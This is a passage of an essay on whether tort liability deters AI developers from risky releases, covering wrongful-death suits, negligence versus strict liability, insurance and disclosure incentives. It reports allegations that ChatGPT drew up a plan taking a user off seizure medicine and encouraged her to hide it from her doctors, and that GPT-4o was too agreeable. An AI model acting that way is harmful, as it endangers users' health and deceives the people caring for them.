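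Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu made a similar argument in October 2026, when they sued over the death of their daughter Bowen, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan that took her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants but is less strict about giving regulated medical advice. Her parents say the limit on medication advice should have been as firm as the one on copyrighted text.

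Neither family has proved its case. OpenAI could reply that blocking a song lyric harms nobody, whereas refusing to discuss medicines or suicide could hurt people who need help. Even without a verdict, though, a developer can see that a jury will ask why it didn't use a safeguard it had. It gets much less guidance on how long to look for dangers nobody has seen yet.

The law on AI agents is even less clear. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that nobody knows whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when those actions will bind the person who used the agent. It also warned that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be enforceable. The uncertainty is real, though companies also have a reason to stress it to investors, who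 can sue over undisclosed risks. A company that can't predict which rule will apply can't easily design its testing around one.

### The sanction is large enough

Damages for a single death are probably too small to change the release date of a major model. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove that rushing GPT-4o to market had raised OpenAI's valuation by "hundreds of billions of dollars". Nobody has shown how much of the valuation came from the timing of one launch. But even a gain of $1 billion would pay for more than 160 awards of $6 million, the amount jurors gave K.G.M. in the Los Angeles social media trial. A company has more to fear if thousands of people sue, or if jurors consider its wealth when they set punitive damages.

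A catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer has the assets to pay for. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay full damages judgment-proof, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care and is therefore not liable, which gives it a financial reason to do so.

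Ramakrishnan gives a second, more detailed example, in which a company with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. With no precautions, the chance of that harm is 2%. A basic safety programme costing $10 million cuts it to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. He does not work out the totals. The calculation in this table, which is not his, treats each cost as the full price of the programme and assumes that a company found liable loses all of its $5 billion.

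| Safety programme | Cost to society | Cost to the company under strict liability | Under negligence, if the court requires the advanced programme | Under negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | $2,010 million | **$60 million** | $60 million | **$60 million** |
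| Advanced, $50 million | $1,050 million | $75 million | **$50 million** | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | **$400 million** | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. Society does best with the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million and leaves $200 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, because it pays $10 million and has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. If a negligence court requires the advanced programme, the company adopts it and owes no damages. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, the company chooses the basic one instead.

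This result only partly supports Ramakrishnan, who expects negligence to give the company a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programmes. If the company takes no precautions, it expects to lose just $100 million, so no liability rule that takes only its assets can make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs $150 million and avoids $800 million of harm, so a jury that applied the Hand formula correctly would require it. A more lenient jury that accepted the advanced programme would get a safer model, because the company would spend $50 million on that programme to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

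In practice the company can't be sure what jurors will require, and Ramakrishnan says that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely their verdict follows the reduction in risk. If the company would certainly lose with only the basic programme, the advanced one is cheaper for it as long as the chance of losing with that programme is below 40%. The company is therefore more likely to take partial care if jurors give some credit for it than if they accept only perfection.

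The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company needs about $30 billion before it will adopt the comprehensive programme under a negligence rule that requires the programme, and $37.5 billion under strict liability. Anthropic has more than both amounts, so it would adopt the programme under either rule.

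Even with Anthropic's wealth, liability gives it too little incentive to prevent larger disasters, because it can't pay more than it has. Under strict liability, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save a company with Anthropic's cash about $130 million at most, whether the catastrophe cost $200 billion or $5 trillion. If it cost $5 trillion, the same cut would be worth $5 billion to society. Victims might also have to share Anthropic's money with the cloud providers to which it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars. But CBS News reports that the business is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion, and shareholders would lose that too if a disaster destroyed the company.

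Liability can even make a company more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has caused $20 billion of harm and is waiting for the trial. Its shareholders will probably lose everything. If it rushes out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $30 billion, they could end up with $15 billion, and if the model fails or hurts more people, they are no worse off. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence standard reduces the temptation, because the developer may still win the first case and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. He doesn't think it removes the temptation, and he worries most about a developer in financial trouble that decides to race faster towards superhuman AI.

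### Insurers of AI risk

In theory, an insurer could make the risk of a later lawsuit affect a developer at the time of release, by refusing cover if the developer hadn't tested enough. The insurer may demand more care than the developer would take without insurance. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The owner doesn't gain from protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does.

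CSIS describes how fire insurers founded the body that still writes American fire codes and how car insurers paid for the crash tests that influenced car design. A few insurers are beginning to do something similar for AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. These policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million each, and more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

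AI developers have little insurance compared with the risk. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 0.15% of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, some of it from its own funds, according to Semafor. An insurer that can lose no more than $300 million has little reason to pay for research that would prevent a $200 billion loss.

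Insurers also can't easily increase their cover. CSIS names three basic obstacles: the largest possible loss is too great, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and insurers can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims from different customers at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on premiums from customers without losses to pay the claims of the rest. Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe. CSIS recommends licensed inspectors, a national database of AI incidents and a federal fund for the worst losses. Until something like that exists, insurers are more likely to avoid covering a dangerous release than to prevent one.

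### The sanction reaches the people who decide

Executives decide when to release a product, but the company pays the damages if it is held liable. American law generally also lets a victim sue an executive who personally took part in the wrongdoing. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued Sam Altman, along with unnamed employees and investors, and Bowen Wan's parents have sued Altman too. However, companies often agree to pay their executives' legal costs and damages, so the main burden of a suit on an executive may be time and embarrassment rather than money.

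A bankruptcy would be much more painful for an AI company's officers and directors. Ramakrishnan notes that they could expect to lose money, reputation and power even if the government rescued the company. Other pressures on them are weaker. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters after the company sells shares to the public. Investors could not vote them out over a reckless release. Nor could they do so over an expensive delay, so the founders will be free to be more careful than investors want.

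Bad publicity from litigation may deter companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who writes that several empirical studies have found this. One study Fitzpatrick cites is about companies that committed criminal fraud. A company that cheats its own customers can expect them to leave. The effect may be weaker when the victims are strangers, such as the people shot at Florida State University, because the chatbot's ordinary users have lost nothing.

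AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry and cause a public backlash, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage from its accident, and careful rivals would bear some of the rest. Sharing a reputation could lead companies to watch one another, as nuclear operators do, but it weakens each company's own reason to be careful.

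### Fear of lawsuits does not discourage looking for risks

Ramakrishnan thinks this premise is false to a worrying extent. When a company tests a dangerous product, the results may help a victim prove that the product can cause such an injury. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same problem for decades. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them another.

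In most dangerous industries, a regulator pushes companies to find out whether their products cause harm. The Environmental Protection Agency can require chemical companies to test their products, for example, and car regulators can investigate defects. AI developers face much less of this pressure. State laws now make the largest ones assess catastrophic risks but do not require them to find out whether long conversations harm depressed users.

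A developer's fear of creating evidence against itself can also affect how it releases a model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show that a criminal used it for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence law, the developer must weigh that advantage against the danger that a jury will call open release careless. Strict liability removes that danger, because the developer owes the same damages however careless it was.

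A company that finds a problem and fixes it is better off in court than one that never looked. Ignorance is a poor defence in a negligence case, and most participants in Viscusi's experiment wanted to punish a carmaker that had done no risk analysis.

This reply works if the company can fix what it finds. It is less convincing if the test reveals a danger that would take a year to remove, or that nobody knows how to remove, and the company wants to release the model anyway. In court, that company would be better off if it had never run the test. Such findings are probably more common in AI than in most industries, since developers can't yet reliably remove a dangerous tendency from a model. The premise therefore fails for serious risks that current methods can't fix, which are the cases that matter most.

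Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, two law professors whose 2022 article Ramakrishnan discusses, argue that negligence suits reveal information because the plaintiff's lawyers have to investigate the company to prove it was careless. The Raines' allegations about GPT-4o's release are an example.

Both effects can occur at the same company. Lawsuits uncover existing documents, and the fear of lawsuits affects which documents employees write. A jury may eventually read a safety researcher's email saying that a model needs two more months of testing, but there will be no such email if the company's lawyers have told staff to raise these concerns only in meetings. Jacob and Shapira's effect is stronger for harm that has already happened, and Ramakrishnan's is stronger for dangers that nobody has investigated.

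There is little direct evidence of how much AI developers hold back, partly because a decision not to run a test rarely leaves a record. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Bowen Wan's parents are now using it against the company. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next version should contain fewer firm rules. Securities law, however, required Anthropic to tell investors about serious risks, whatever its lawyers thought of future negligence suits. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that people had used its models, despite its safeguards, in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, and a plaintiff could try to quote that admission in court.

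Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the liability of developers that remain ignorant of their risks. A developer that negligently hurt someone would pay extra damages if it had neither found and disclosed the incident nor made a reasonable effort to. It would also pay extra if it hadn't regularly hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had hired no such investigators would be personally liable. A developer could also face penalties, and its officers personal liability, for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

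The penalty for not hiring investigators is the most promising, because a company can see in advance exactly what it has to do. The rule about rivals' precautions would also make the standard clearer. But it might discourage companies from adopting a new safeguard that they expected to become compulsory for them once a rival matched it, or encourage a leading company to adopt expensive safeguards that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Extra damages would not deter a company already facing bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any of these changes would be enough.

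### What companies changed after families sued

The clearest changes came after lawsuits. OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most" on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. According to Bloomberg Law, the post outlined safeguards the company hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services. A month later, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. In October 2025, a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

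These changes might have happened without the lawsuits. The press covered the Raines' suit widely on the day they filed it, so OpenAI was responding to publicity as well as to a legal claim. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered several chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, shortly before Character.AI's announcement, and senators were proposing to ban such chatbots for minors. Lawsuits can still deserve some of the credit, because the one Setzer's mother filed helped bring the problem to the attention of reporters and legislators.

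The withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to attribute to the lawsuits. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK, the day after Bowen Wan died and ten days after a judge coordinated the twelve California suits. But OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August 2025, when it launched a newer one, and brought it back after users complained. Critics had also called GPT-4o too agreeable, which was a reason to replace it even without the lawsuits.

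All of these changes concerned products that people were already using. Fixing a product after an accident carries little legal risk, because American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the company was careless before. The changes may also make the next model safer, if the company now tests for long conversations and distressed users from the start. That would affect conduct before release, but only for a harm over which somebody has already sued.

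There is little evidence about release decisions themselves. Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations showed that it needed more testing. It warned that this could weaken its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company thus recognises that lawsuits are a risk and that delays could hurt its business, but this does not show that fear of a lawsuit has ever caused a delay. When Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking model in April 2026, it had other good reasons, including the damage that criminals could do and the likely reaction of governments.

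### Whether lawsuits or advance rules should lead

Weil still wants tort law to be the main way of governing AI. To address the insolvency problem, he would make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe, through extra damages in smaller cases. In Ramakrishnan's example, the company can pay only $5 billion of the $200 billion harm, which leaves $195 billion unpaid. With the basic programme, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, so the unpaid part of the expected harm is $1.95 billion. If courts could collect the unpaid expected harm under each programme through the model's smaller accidents, the company's total expected cost would be $2.01 billion with the basic programme, $1.05 billion with the advanced one and $400 million with the comprehensive one. These equal the costs to society, so the company would choose the comprehensive programme.

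The arithmetic works, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and divide the liability for it among smaller accidents. There would also have to be enough smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. An AI agent that steals from a few customers may be a useful warning about an agent that could steal from a bank, but a model that can help make a biological weapon may cause no small accidents before somebody uses it. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would bring some of the payment forward, but Anthropic's warning suggests that insurers can't yet sell enough of it.

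Ramakrishnan has changed his emphasis more than once. In May 2024 he, van der Merwe and Anderljung wrote that tort law had an important but "subsidiary" role. That September he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because the science of AI safety was young, highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought such abilities were emerging, and he now considers advance rules urgent. He wants the government or independent experts to check that developers look for risks and reduce them before anyone gets hurt.

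He still thinks negligence is the best form of liability for AI. Advance rules would also make negligence law work better, because a developer required to test for a danger could no longer gain by not looking, and jurors would have a record from before the accident. Regulators would still have to decide how much testing is enough for a disaster that has never happened, which is also a problem for Weil's proposal. But they could order the tests before release, without needing a smaller accident first or a company rich enough to pay for the larger one.
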